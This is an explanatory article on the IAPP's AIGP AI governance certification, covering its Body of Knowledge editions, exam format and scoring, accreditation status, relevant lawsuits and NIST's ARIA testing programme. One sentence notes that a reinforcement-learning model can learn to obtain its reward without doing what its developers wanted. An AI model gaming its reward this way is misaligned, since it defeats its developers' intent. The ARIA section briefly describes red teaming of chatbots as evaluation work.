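# The IAPP AIGP Body of Knowledge: what the AI governance exam covers and how its outline has changed

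## What the Body of Knowledge is and how it shapes the exam

The Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) is a certification in AI governance, which means setting and enforcing the rules for how an organisation builds, buys and uses AI. Candidates earn it by passing a single multiple-choice exam. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a not-for-profit founded in 2000, runs the programme. Its other main certifications cover privacy law, privacy programme management and privacy technology. More than 41,000 people hold an IAPP certification, according to the IAPP's *Certification FAQs*.

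The IAPP publishes a Body of Knowledge for each of its certifications, which outlines the knowledge and skills that the exam may test. In its general candidate handbook, the IAPP (2025) promises that every question will fall within the outline's topics and subtopics. When the IAPP released the first AIGP outline in June 2023, its certification director, Doug Forman, said candidates should have "a degree of familiarity" with anything on it. In its AIGP handbook, the IAPP (2024) also required people to earn 20 continuing-education credits in each two-year term after passing the exam, on subjects that correspond to the outline.

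The IAPP has published three main editions of the Body of Knowledge. The 2023 outline had seven domains, or top-level parts. The 2025 outline had four. The 2026 outline, in force since 2 February 2026, keeps those four domains and revises their contents.

The intended audience is wide. In 2024 the IAPP recommended the credential to people in AI compliance, risk management, and legal and governance work, as well as to data scientists, AI project managers, model operations teams (who keep trained models running), social scientists and "trust professionals". The IAPP is still working out who belongs to the profession. On 30 September 2026, Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework* introduced a scheme that sorts the work into executive functions and a range of professional profiles.

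### From domain to question

The 2026 outline divides its four domains into thirteen competencies, which are broad areas of knowledge with labels such as I.A or II.C. Each competency contains several performance indicators. A performance indicator is a single task or piece of knowledge, and question writers base their questions on these indicators.

Domain I, for example, covers the foundations of AI governance. Its first competency, I.A, is understanding what AI is and why it needs governance. One indicator under I.A asks candidates to "identify and apply the common principles of responsible AI". This indicator appears in both the 2026 outline and the IAPP's *AIGP Body of Knowledge and Exam Blueprint* (2025). The IAPP's examples of these principles are fairness, safety and reliability, privacy and security, transparency and explainability, accountability, and human-centricity (designing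 AI around the people it affects).

A sample question in the IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) shows what "identify" means in practice. Candidates must choose whether an AI system is explainable when its input, output and functioning are understandable to human beings, disclosed to them, designed by them or documented by them. The correct answer is "understandable". Disclosure belongs to the neighbouring principle of transparency, and documentation is a common means to accountability, so a candidate who only vaguely associates explainability with openness could easily choose wrongly.

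"Apply" allows harder questions. In an invented example, a question writer describes a lender whose AI system rejects applicants for reasons the lender's own staff cannot follow, then asks what the lender should fix first. The candidate has to recognise the principle from the facts, without seeing it named.

The IAPP advises candidates to judge difficulty by these opening verbs. It matches the verbs to levels of Bloom's Taxonomy, a ranking of cognitive skills that educators use to set learning objectives. The table below pairs each level with an indicator from the 2025 outline that uses a matching verb.

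| Level, from lowest to highest | What it involves | Indicator with a matching verb |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Recalling facts and basic concepts | Define roles and responsibilities for AI governance (I.B) |
| Understand | Explaining ideas | Identify the types of risks and harms that AI poses (I.A) |
| Apply | Using information in new situations | Apply policies and best practices to designing and building AI (III.A) |
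| Analyse | Drawing connections among ideas | Differentiate approaches to governance by company size, industry and so on (I.B) |
| Evaluate | Justifying a decision | Evaluate and update existing privacy and security policies for AI (I.C) |
| Create | Producing new work | Create and implement policies to manage third-party risk (I.C) |

According to the IAPP, most questions are at the remember/understand and apply/analyse levels. This is to be expected, because a multiple-choice exam can't ask candidates to draft a policy. A candidate who reads "create and implement policies to manage third-party risk" should probably prepare to choose the policy that suits a given supplier.

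The verbs are a rough guide in other ways too. On Bloom's list, "define" means stating a definition from memory, which is about the easiest task on an exam. But defining roles and responsibilities in a company means deciding who does what, which is closer to design. All 17 indicators in Domain II of the 2025 outline, which covers laws and standards, begin with "understand", so a candidate can't use the verb to tell an easy legal topic from a difficult one.

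The IAPP publishes an exam blueprint alongside the indicators, giving the minimum and maximum number of questions for each domain and competency. The 2025 blueprint allotted four to six questions to I.A. I.A has four indicators, so one of them, the principles of responsible AI, would probably yield one question, perhaps two. The ratio is similar across the whole 2025 outline, which has 60 indicators for an exam with 85 scored questions. Skipping a single topic, or learning it in great depth, therefore changes a candidate's score little.

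### Format and scoring

The exam has 100 questions, of which 85 are scored. Testing organisations commonly use unscored questions to try out new material. Testing time is 2.75 hours, or 99 seconds a question. Some IAPP documents give three hours, which includes an optional 15-minute break, according to the IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates* page. Candidates must submit their first 50 answers before the break and cannot go back to them.

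Most candidates sit the exam on a computer, either at a test centre or at home, supervised remotely by the testing company Pearson VUE. The IAPP also holds occasional paper sittings. Its *AIGP Certification Exam* page lists one at its Seattle conference on 9 October 2026.

In 2024 every question had one correct answer and three plausible wrong ones. The exam now also includes multi-select questions, in which a candidate must pick, for example, three correct options out of five, so older descriptions of the format are incomplete. The IAPP gives no partial credit for multi-select questions. A blind guess has a one in four chance of being right on a traditional question and a one in ten chance on a three-from-five question. Under the 2024 rules, a wrong answer was penalized no more than a blank, so guessing was still worthwhile. In one official multi-select sample, candidates must choose the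 three measures a team should track once a model is in use. The correct options are data drift (a change in the incoming data over time), data quality, and latency and computational metrics. The wrong options are historical training data and internal training processes.

The published figure for case studies is also dated. The IAPP stated in its 2024 handbook that about 30% of questions related to case studies, which are short accounts of a realistic problem in building or using AI. In its February 2026 study guide, the IAPP still describes case studies as part of the exam but gives no percentage, though the share may well still be near 30%.

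To pass, a candidate needs a scaled score of 300 on a range from 100 to 500. The scaled score is not a percentage, so 300 does not mean 60% of questions correct. The IAPP first sets a cut score, which is the number of scored questions that a minimally competent candidate should get right. To do this, it gives the exam a trial run, analyses the results statistically, and then has a panel of experts review the whole exam and each question. It then converts the cut score to 300 and a perfect raw score to 500.

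The IAPP illustrates the conversion from raw to scaled scores with a fictional exam of 75 scored questions and a raw pass mark of 50. Fifty correct answers, or two-thirds of the questions, convert to a score of 300. Each correct answer above 25 adds eight points, so scores range from 100 for 25 or fewer correct answers to 500 for all 75. The proportion needed to pass the AIGP may be higher or lower, and candidates cannot work it out from their results because the IAPP does not tell them how many questions they answered correctly.

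The IAPP converts scores to a common scale because it uses several versions of the exam, which it calls forms. Some questions recur across forms and others do not, so one form may be slightly harder than another. On the common scale, a 300 represents the same standard on every form. The IAPP also tells candidates that there is "no scaling", but in context this seems to mean only that every question carries the same weight.

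Candidates receive a percentage for each domain, but no domain has a minimum score, and only the total determines whether they pass. A lawyer with a weak grasp of how teams test models can make up the marks on legislation, and an engineer can do the reverse. An employer can therefore infer from the credential that its holder passed overall, but not that the holder is strong in a particular area such as AI law.

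The credential also does not show work experience. The IAPP set no prerequisites in its 2024 handbook, although it described the exam there as a test of "professional competence and experience". It advises at least 30 hours of study. Candidates who pass must join the IAPP or pay a maintenance fee before their certification becomes active.

### Who decides the content

Each IAPP certification has an exam development board, which approves the pass mark. According to the IAPP's *Exam Development Boards roles and expectations*, board members also update the Body of Knowledge, write and edit questions, approve finished exam forms, and examine statistics on how questions performed. They comment on the job task analysis, a survey that asks practitioners what their work consists of. The IAPP says boards turn the answers to such large surveys into lists of topics. Members are volunteers who serve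 three-year terms and must hold the certification their board covers.

The IAPP's *AIGP Exam Development Board* page listed 19 members in February 2026. Most work in business, at companies that include Google, Mastercard, Merck, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The board also includes a law-firm partner, a few independent consultants and one member affiliated with Stanford. None lists a regulator or other government body as an employer. Twelve of the 19 also hold at least one of the IAPP's privacy certifications. Such a board is well placed to know the daily work of governance staff in large companies, and its outline is likely to lean towards corporate practice and privacy.

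In June 2023 Forman expected a review of the outline every six months, because the field was moving so fast. Since the 2025 edition, the commitment has been to review it every year and update it if the board finds it necessary. A typical annual update replaces 10% to 15% of the exam's content. The slower cycle gives candidates and course writers a more stable outline, but the exam can fall a year or more behind the law.

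Candidates must receive at least 90 days' notice before new content appears in the exam. For the 2026 outline, notice was due by 4 November 2025. The board approved version 2.0.1 of the 2025 outline on 21 January 2025, only 13 days before it took effect. But that version replaced version 2.0.0, and the notice period presumably ran from the earlier text.

Different people write the exam and the courses. The IAPP's training faculty and anyone under contract as an official training partner cannot sit on an exam development board. A separate IAPP training board oversees the AIGP course materials, textbook and practice exam. Trainers know the outline but never see live questions, so the IAPP's own textbook and practice exam are interpretations of the outline by people who have not seen the test. They are probably good interpretations, but the outline is the safer guide where they differ from it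 in emphasis.

### Accreditation

The IAPP keeps its exam and training staff apart partly because an outside body requires it. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a subsidiary of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), uses an international standard, ISO/IEC 17024, to accredit organisations that certify people. According to ANSI's *Why Pick ANAB ISO/IEC 17024 Accreditation for Personnel Certification Bodies?*, an applicant must show that it has structures and policies to protect impartiality and manage conflicts of interest. Its exam must be fair, valid (it measures the competence the job requires) and reliable (it measures that competence consistently). Assessors visit in person to check.

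ANAB has not accredited the AIGP. In its September 2025 handbook, the IAPP lists the AIGP among four unaccredited certifications and says these follow the same policies and procedures as the accredited ones. The AIGP was still unaccredited in June 2026, when the IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* page named only four credentials, all in privacy. Hulefeld writes in *ANSI's gold standard goes global* that those four have been accredited since 2015. The IAPP's FAQs could mislead readers, because the association writes there that its "certifications are recognized" by ANAB without listing the exceptions.

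The IAPP runs all of these exams, and assessors have examined its methods for the privacy credentials, which is some reason to believe its claim of equal rigour. But no outside assessor has tested whether the AIGP exam itself is valid and reliable. Validity is harder to take on trust here than reliability because it depends on a settled picture of the job, which the IAPP was still drawing up in September 2026.

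On a profile page titled *The International Association of Privacy Professionals*, the IAPP explains why two of its other credentials, those for privacy law in Canada and Asia, are unaccredited: they are its smallest designations and lack the test data needed to apply. It does not extend that explanation to the AIGP. If the IAPP applied now, it would also have to take into account a new edition of the standard, ISO/IEC 17024:2026, for which ANSI already offers transition training to accredited bodies.

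## The first outline, 2023: seven domains

The IAPP released version 1.0.0 of the Body of Knowledge in June 2023, about seven months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. There was no AIGP course or exam yet. The IAPP's trainers and question writers worked from the outline.

The IAPP wrote the outline with the advisory board of its AI Governance Center, which it had opened earlier that year. Contributors came from privacy, law, ethics, academia and computer science. IBM employees commented on successive drafts, and IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, was on the board. Doug Forman said in the IAPP's announcement that so many people volunteered that the IAPP worked "much more quickly than we normally would". Its training team then built the course in 17 weeks, although its courses typically take a year, partly by inviting experts to the IAPP's headquarters to record video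 lessons.

Brenda Leong, a partner at the AI law firm BNH.ai, reviewed those lessons as executive editor. Leong argued that privacy professionals were "as well positioned as anyone" to lead on AI, because companies were already giving them the job and because the risks of AI models overlap with those of handling personal data. The first reason doesn't show that the companies were right. The second is stronger but covers only some of the risks. A privacy officer knows how to question the source of a dataset but may have no idea whether a model is accurate enough to use. Leong called privacy only a "sufficient place to start". The IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook 2023* (2024) goes further and describes responsible AI as "largely a discrete domain of knowledge".

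By March 2024 more than 4,000 people had signed up for the training, according to the IAPP (2024). The exam went on sale on 2 April 2024 at $649 for members and $799 for others. *Critical insights from the IAPP Global Privacy Summit 2024* (Swift, 2024) reports that 200 people took it two days later at the summit in Washington. They waited until late April for their results.

The first outline had seven domains, but the IAPP's announcement mentions "six main parts" made up of activities, perhaps because the seventh domain contained questions instead. A knowledge map in the IAPP's *AI Governance* (2023) covers the same material in eight rows because it splits the sixth domain in two.

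### Domain I: what AI is

The 2023 outline began with definitions of AI and identified four elements that recur in legal ones: a technology, some degree of automation, a role for humans (who set objectives or supply data) and an output. An influential definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, contains all four. The current text of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can affect its surroundings. Under this definition, systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

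The OECD adopted that wording in November 2023, between the release of the outline and the first exam. It added "content" to cover the text, images and other output of generative AI. It also made clear that a system's objectives may be implicit, so nobody needs to have written them down. A spam filter and a chatbot both meet the definition, but a spreadsheet that adds up a column doesn't, because a person has specified exactly how it gets from input to output.

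Domain I also covered the main ways of training a machine-learning model, meaning a program that picks up patterns from data:

- In supervised learning, developers give the model examples with the right answers attached, such as past loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted".
- In unsupervised learning, the data has no such labels, and the model looks for structure by itself, for instance by grouping similar customers.
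- Semi-supervised learning combines a small labelled set with a large unlabelled one, which saves money when labelling requires an expert.
- In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions and receives rewards or penalties, much as a program learns a game by playing it.

These differences matter for governance because they affect where to look for problems. A supervised model can reproduce the bias in its labels, while a reinforcement-learning model can learn to get its reward without doing what its developers wanted.

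The technology stack is the set of layers behind an AI product, with applications and platforms at the top, models in the middle, and computing infrastructure (software, servers and chips) at the bottom. A company may sell a chatbot that runs on a second company's model in a third company's data centre, so its governance staff need to know which supplier controls what.

Candidates also had to know the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists the framework's five dimensions, in slightly modified form, as people and planet, application context, data and input, AI model, and task and output. The domain ended with the history of AI, from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, to the "winters", when funding and interest collapsed. The IAPP dropped the history in 2025. A governance professional can do the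 job without it, although knowing about the winters helps in judging sales claims.

### Domain II: harms and principles

Domain II grouped the harms of AI by who or what they affect. The table lists the outline's categories, with an invented example of each.

| Who or what is harmed | Harms in the 2023 outline | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | Loss of civil rights, economic opportunity or safety | A benefits system wrongly cuts off a claimant |
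| A group | Discrimination against a subgroup | A skin-cancer detector misses more tumours on dark skin |
| Society | Damage to democracy, trust in government, access to education or jobs | Fake recordings of a candidate circulate before an election |
| A company or institution | Reputational, cultural or economic damage, and risks from moving too fast | An airline's chatbot promises refunds that the airline doesn't offer |
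| An ecosystem | Damage to natural resources, the environment or supply chains | A data centre draws down a town's water supply |

One failure can belong in several rows. The faulty cancer detector harms individual patients and a group, and then the hospital that bought it. The categories work best as a checklist for finding people a project team has forgotten. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) notes that the people a system harms are not always its users. The categories don't show which harm to tackle first. NIST's definition of risk helps with that, because it combines how likely an event is with how bad its consequences would be.

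The next topic was the traits of trustworthy AI. The outline's list closely resembled the one NIST had published five months earlier: valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair. The outline added "human-centric". NIST's main point is that the traits conflict with each other, which candidates can miss if they learn them as a list. When data is scarce, for example, techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate, which can affect whether it treats people fairly. NIST doesn't rank the traits but leaves the trade-offs to the people responsible, who should be able to justify their choices openly.

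The third topic was ethical guidance. The IAPP listed the OECD's AI principles, UNESCO's recommendation, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the guidelines of an EU expert group, the Asilomar principles (which researchers drew up at a 2017 conference), an ethics initiative of the engineering body IEEE, and an action plan that the French data protection authority had published only a month earlier.

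The OECD's principles are the most useful of these to know well, since governments have built on them and they stayed in later editions of the outline. The OECD adopted them in May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and they now have 47 adherents, according to the OECD. They aren't legally binding, although adherents are expected to do their best to follow them. There are five:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality.
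2. Human rights, democratic values and the rule of law. AI should respect all three, which includes treating people fairly and protecting their privacy. Organisations need safeguards such as human oversight, and these must also address misuse.
3. Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with AI, and anyone it harms should get enough information to challenge the result. A plain account of how the system reached its output is required only "where feasible and useful".
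4. Robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly even under foreseeable misuse, and people should be able to override, repair or retire them safely.
5. Accountability. Those who build and run a system answer for it according to their roles. They keep its data and decisions traceable and manage its risks throughout its life.

The OECD revised its AI Principles in May 2024, a month after the first exam, so the first candidates had studied a slightly different text. It added the passages on misuse and on overriding a system, along with references to misinformation and environmental sustainability, and moved traceability and risk management under accountability.

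### Domain III: existing law

Most of the law that applies to AI predates the current technology. Vogel et al. (2024) warn that organisations that build, buy, license or deploy AI must consider their own liability. They cite Stanford's AI Index, which recorded more than 100 AI-related cases in the United States in 2022, 6.5 times as many as in 2016.

The IAPP's 2023 outline listed privacy, non-discrimination, consumer protection, product safety and intellectual property law, plus the EU's rules on how online platforms recommend content. It gave the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, its own competency. The examples below are more recent than the outline but involve the same legal questions.

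Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for each use of personal data. In April 2025 the Italian data protection authority fined Luka, the US company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. The authority found that Luka had not properly identified its legal basis, that its privacy policy was inadequate, and that it had no working age checks even though it claimed to exclude children. A privacy officer could have spotted all three problems without knowing how the model worked, which supports Leong's argument.

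Discrimination cases are harder, because the company that makes the decision may not be the one that built the tool. In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man in his 40s, sued Workday, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday's software helps employers screen job applicants, but Workday wasn't the employer, so the court first had to decide whether the law applied to it. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court found no support for calling Workday an employment agency, since nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants.

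In May 2025 the court let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, a step that required Mobley to meet only a lenient standard, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Workday then argued, as HR Dive reported, that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral hurts one group more than others. Two federal appeals courts had taken that view, but the California district court hearing the case had rejected it in 2017. This matters because applicants can rarely prove that anyone meant an algorithm to discriminate. The suit was still going in June 2026, when Judge Rita Lin allowed newer claims under California law, as People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) reported. No court has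 yet found that Workday's software discriminated. For exam candidates, the most important part of the case is the agency ruling, which means that vendors as well as their customers may face discrimination claims.

Consumer protection law is mostly used against companies that exaggerate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a long-standing federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and used it against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The FTC's final order, in February 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. It also barred DoNotPay from claiming that its service matches a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

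Intellectual property law is less settled. In November 2025 a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the underlying models had memorised the lyrics, and that this counted as copying. In the same month the High Court in London ruled differently on an image generator in Getty Images' case against Stability AI. It held that the model was not itself an infringing copy because it did not store the photographs used in training. Both rulings can stand because the systems and statutes differ, but a company that offers one model in both countries has to plan for both.

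Product liability law makes producers pay for harm from defective products, and lawyers have argued for decades about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claims proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge treated the app as a product where the complaint concerned its design, such as missing age checks, but not where it concerned ideas expressed in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which was still a proposal when candidates studied it in 2023, expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

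### Domains IV to VI: drafts, the life cycle and the governance programme

Domain IV covered AI-specific laws and standards, though much of this material was not yet law. Candidates had to know the EU AI Act's risk categories, requirements and enforcement rules. But when the IAPP released the outline, the European Parliament had only just adopted its negotiating position and still had to negotiate a final text with member governments. The outline used the Parliament's term "foundation models", which negotiators later replaced with "general-purpose AI models". By the first exam, the Parliament had approved the final text, but the Act had not yet entered into force.

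The domain also included Canada's Bill C-27, which contained a proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, and China's draft rules on generative AI. The Canadian bill never passed. China issued its final rules in July 2023, within weeks of the outline's release.

Teaching drafts was defensible, because a company that waited for the final EU text would have had less time to prepare, and the Act's basic design, with stricter duties for riskier uses, survived the negotiations. Testing candidates on drafts was harder to justify, because someone who knew the newer version could be marked wrong if the question writers hadn't kept up. The rest of Domain IV was less exposed to this problem, since it compared published risk-management frameworks, including NIST's.

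Domain V covered the planning, design, development and implementation of an AI system. Candidates learned, for example, that a team should define the business problem before choosing a model, and should keep some data out of training to test the model on cases it hasn't seen. Domain VI covered much the same sequence from the governance side: who is responsible, how to assess a project's risks, and how to monitor a system after release. Topics such as testing therefore appeared in both domains, and the IAPP merged such overlapping indicators in 2025.

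### Domain VII: open questions

Unlike in the other domains, the indicators in the last one were questions. The legal ones covered how the law should divide responsibility for harm among developers, deployers and users, and whether AI systems can respect intellectual property rights. Others covered whether users should be able to opt out and have a non-AI alternative, and how workers can learn the skills they will need. The rest were about auditing, including how to build a global profession of certified auditors and which systems should face outside audits.

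These are good questions for a governance professional to think about, but they fit badly into the exam. Each exam question then allowed only one correct answer, and a question like "how do we build a profession of auditors?" doesn't have a single correct answer.

A question writer could get around this by testing whether candidates understand why an issue is unresolved. Suppose a hospital retrains a developer's model on its own records, and the model then misses a diagnosis. The exam could ask why liability is hard to assign, and the correct option would be that both organisations' choices may have contributed to the error. That question has a defensible answer, and it fits the knowledge map, which gives the domain's aim as "awareness" of the issues. It doesn't test whether the candidate could argue for a particular way of dividing the blame, which would take an essay or an interview.

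Even questions of this kind go out of date as courts and legislatures settle the issues. "It is unclear whether software is a product" would have been a safe correct answer in 2023 but a poor one for the EU by late 2026. Domain VII needed to be revised more often than any other part of the outline, and it tested the least. The IAPP removed it in 2025, saying it wanted to concentrate on practical responsibilities, "not theoretical questions".

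## The 2025 rewrite: four domains built around development and deployment

The 2023 outline covered the AI life cycle twice, from the technical side in Domain V and from the governance side in Domain VI. The exam development board's rewrite, which took effect on 3 February 2025, divides the material by role instead. Domain III covers building an AI model, and Domain IV covers choosing and deploying one. The first two domains cover the background needed for both. The table below matches the old domains to the new ones by subject.

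| 2023 domain | Where its content went in 2025 |
|---|---|
| I. What AI is | I.A, without the history and the more technical material |
| II. Harms and principles | I.A, with the OECD's principles in II.D |
| III. Existing law | II.A (privacy law) and II.B (other existing law) |
| IV. AI-specific laws and standards | II.C (the EU AI Act) and II.D (standards) |
| V. The life cycle | Mostly Domain III, with deployment in Domain IV |
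| VI. The governance programme | I.B and I.C for roles and policies, Domains III and IV for risk assessment and monitoring |
| VII. Open questions | Removed |

The IAPP gave four aims for version 2:

1. Provide a fuller grounding in AI and in why it needs its own approach to governance.
2. Reflect current laws, regulations and industry standards.
3. Distinguish more clearly between governing the development, deployment and use of AI.
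4. Concentrate on the practical responsibilities that governance professionals face every day.

The third aim influenced the rewrite most. Four of the six new performance indicators listed by the IAPP concern the differences between developers and deployers or the decisions a deployer makes. One of the other two covers characteristics that make AI hard to govern, such as opacity and speed, and the other covers a testing programme called ARIA. The board also turned some competencies into indicators. The exam probably changed less than the new layout suggests, since the IAPP told candidates that the new exam forms were updated versions of the existing ones.

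### What the IAPP removed

The IAPP says it also removed Domain VII, the history of AI, laws and frameworks not yet approved or adopted, and material it considered too technical and unrelated to governance.

The outline no longer includes the technology stack, but candidates still need some technical knowledge. They now have to know how small models differ from large ones and what changes when a company runs a model on its own premises. Buyers have to make those choices, so the board seems to have replaced general technical background with the technical knowledge buyers need.

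Parts of Domain VII also survived in a more practical form. Audits are now a routine activity in both Domain III and Domain IV, and the old question about workers' skills is reduced to "workforce readiness", one of the checks before deploying a model. There is no direct counterpart to the question of whether people should be able to opt out and have a non-AI alternative. This is a loss, because a company that screens job applicants with software has to decide whether they may ask for a human reader instead.

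The draft laws are a better test of the board's judgement because we now know what happened to them. DLA Piper's *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again* (2025) reported that Canada's Bill C-27, which included a proposed AI act, died when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025. The board approved version 2.0.1 fifteen days later. But if the IAPP gave candidates its usual 90 days' notice, it had announced the cut by early November 2024, while the bill was still before Parliament.

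Canada has not revived the AI part of the bill. Its successor, Bill C-36, introduced in June 2026, covers only privacy. DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026) describes this as a deliberate shift, partly in response to industry complaints that the AI act might have been stricter than the EU's. Anyone who memorised the act's duties for "high-impact" systems, such as risk assessments and published system descriptions, would have learned duties that no Canadian statute imposes. C-36 would still make organisations disclose automated decision systems that could have a legal or similarly significant effect on people.

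The EU's AI Liability Directive failed too. It was meant to help people who sue over harm from AI but may be unable to prove what caused it. The European Parliament's history of the proposal, *AI liability directive*, explains that courts could have presumed the causal link unless the defendant rebutted it, and could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The European Commission announced the withdrawal in a work programme it adopted on 11 February 2025, eight days after the new outline took effect. It saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to the IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025). The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October.

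Both cases support the cut, but they are a favourable sample. Three other drafts that candidates studied in 2023 had become law by 2025: the EU AI Act, China's rules on generative AI and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. The drafts still pending were therefore the ones least likely to pass. If the IAPP had applied the same rule in 2023, it would have left out the EU AI Act, which is now the only law with its own competency.

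The rule doesn't explain every omission either. The 2025 outline has no indicator on China's rules, although they were final by then.

The IAPP needed a separate justification for leaving out US state laws, because some had already been enacted. It called them "piecemeal" and feared that they "could easily overwhelm the rest of the exam content". It added that professionals whose organisations were subject to a state law would educate themselves about it. This argument is weak, since it applies equally to the EU AI Act. The concern about overwhelming the exam is more convincing, because Domain II has about 21 questions for 17 indicators and each additional law would have taken questions from other topics.

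Still, Colorado had enacted a broad AI law in 2024, which Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) calls the first comprehensive state law on "high-risk" AI systems. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, so the original never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The replacement applies from 1 January 2027 and focuses on transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review.

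The IAPP therefore spared candidates from studying a law that came to nothing, but this was partly luck. It objected that state laws were piecemeal, and did not predict that Colorado's would fail. Meanwhile, companies that used AI in Colorado had good reason to have their governance staff prepare for the original law. The IAPP added state laws to the outline in 2026.

### NIST's ARIA programme

The board was less cautious about standards. It added an indicator on Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), an evaluation programme that NIST had launched only in May 2024, although the IAPP said it had kept to frameworks that were "globally accepted" or were the foundation for newer ones. NIST (2024) described ARIA as a research effort to help AI evaluators improve their methods. When the outline took effect, NIST had published plans for a pilot but no results.

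ARIA's purpose is to find out what happens when people use an AI application, which a test of the model alone can miss. It has three levels:

- In model testing, evaluators put a fixed set of prompts to the application to check that it does what it should.
- In red teaming, testers attack the application and try to make it break its rules.
- In field testing, people use it for realistic tasks and then fill in a questionnaire.

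*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each of the three scenarios was a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk. In "TV Spoilers", a chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, as a proxy for withholding private or dangerous information. "Meal Planner" tested whether the application respected a user's diet, as a proxy for problems with personalisation, such as harmful bias. "Pathfinder" tested travel advice for confident falsehoods. One suggestion to the red teamers was to get driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu, which no road connects.

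Annotators then assessed the conversations, and NIST combined their judgements with the testers' answers into a score from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. In an example from the full pilot report, NIST (2025) gives one meal-planning application 6.30 for model testing, 3.39 for red teaming and 2.80 for field testing. Its overall score was the worst of the three, 6.30. An average of about 4.2 would have hidden the high model-testing score. Perhaps the fixed prompts were harder on this application because they included a nut allergy and coeliac disease, which many field testers had no reason to mention.

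ARIA does not certify anything, as GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* points out, so a buyer can't ask a supplier for an ARIA certificate. The programme is still running. NIST (2026) listed it as current research in March 2026, and on 18 September NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. By then the IAPP had dropped ARIA from the outline. The three levels of testing are worth knowing, but a candidate in 2025 was studying the design of an experiment whose results had not yet been published.

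### How many questions each domain gets

The midpoints of the IAPP's question ranges for the four domains add up to 85, the number of scored questions, which suggests that the ranges exclude the 15 unscored ones.

| Domain | Questions | Midpoint | Share of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Foundations of AI governance | 16–20 | 18 | 21% |
| II. Laws, standards and frameworks | 19–23 | 21 | 25% |
| III. Governing development | 21–25 | 23 | 27% |
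| IV. Governing deployment and use | 21–25 | 23 | 27% |

At the midpoints of their question ranges, development and deployment together account for 46 of the 85 questions, or about 54%. Any one exam form could have as few as 42 or as many as 50 questions from these two domains (49% to 59%).

The two largest competencies are III.C, on releasing and maintaining a model, and IV.C, on deploying and using one. Together they account for 19 questions at the midpoints of their ranges, one more than all of Domain I. About six questions cover the EU AI Act, so a candidate who mostly studies legislation is preparing for the smaller part of the exam.

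### Domain III: governing development

A hypothetical example illustrates the two largest domains. A software firm builds a tool that scores job applications, and a supermarket chain buys it to shortlist shop staff. The firm is the developer, so most of its work falls under Domain III.

The firm first defines the use case as ranking applicants for entry-level retail jobs by how well they are likely to do the work. If the team instead trained the model to predict whom past managers would have hired, the model would learn the managers' prejudices along with their good judgement.

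The firm then does an impact assessment. It records whom the tool could disadvantage, such as older applicants, disabled people and parents returning to work, and how it will address those risks. It also identifies the laws that apply wherever it plans to sell the tool. The Workday ruling is a reason to take discrimination law seriously even though the firm won't be the employer.

The IAPP suggests two methods for managing the risks this identifies. A probability and severity matrix ranks harms by how likely and how serious they are. Marking down people with career gaps is likely and could keep them from getting a job, so it ranks above a brief outage that delays a few applications. A risk mitigation hierarchy lists possible responses in order of preference, typically with removing a risk ahead of reducing it. The firm might therefore remove career gaps from the model's input rather than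 warn customers about them. It records these design decisions and the reasons for them.

III.B covers data. Say the firm has 200,000 old applications from earlier clients. It must establish and document its right to use them, which is doubtful if the applicants were only applying for a job and never agreed to have their data used to train software. It must also check whether the data suits the purpose, since applications to a bank's head office may reveal little about who will do well in a shop. The firm then documents the data's provenance (where it came from) and lineage (what has happened to it since, such as who cleaned it and merged it with other records). Without this documentation, nobody could trace a strange result to a faulty batch.

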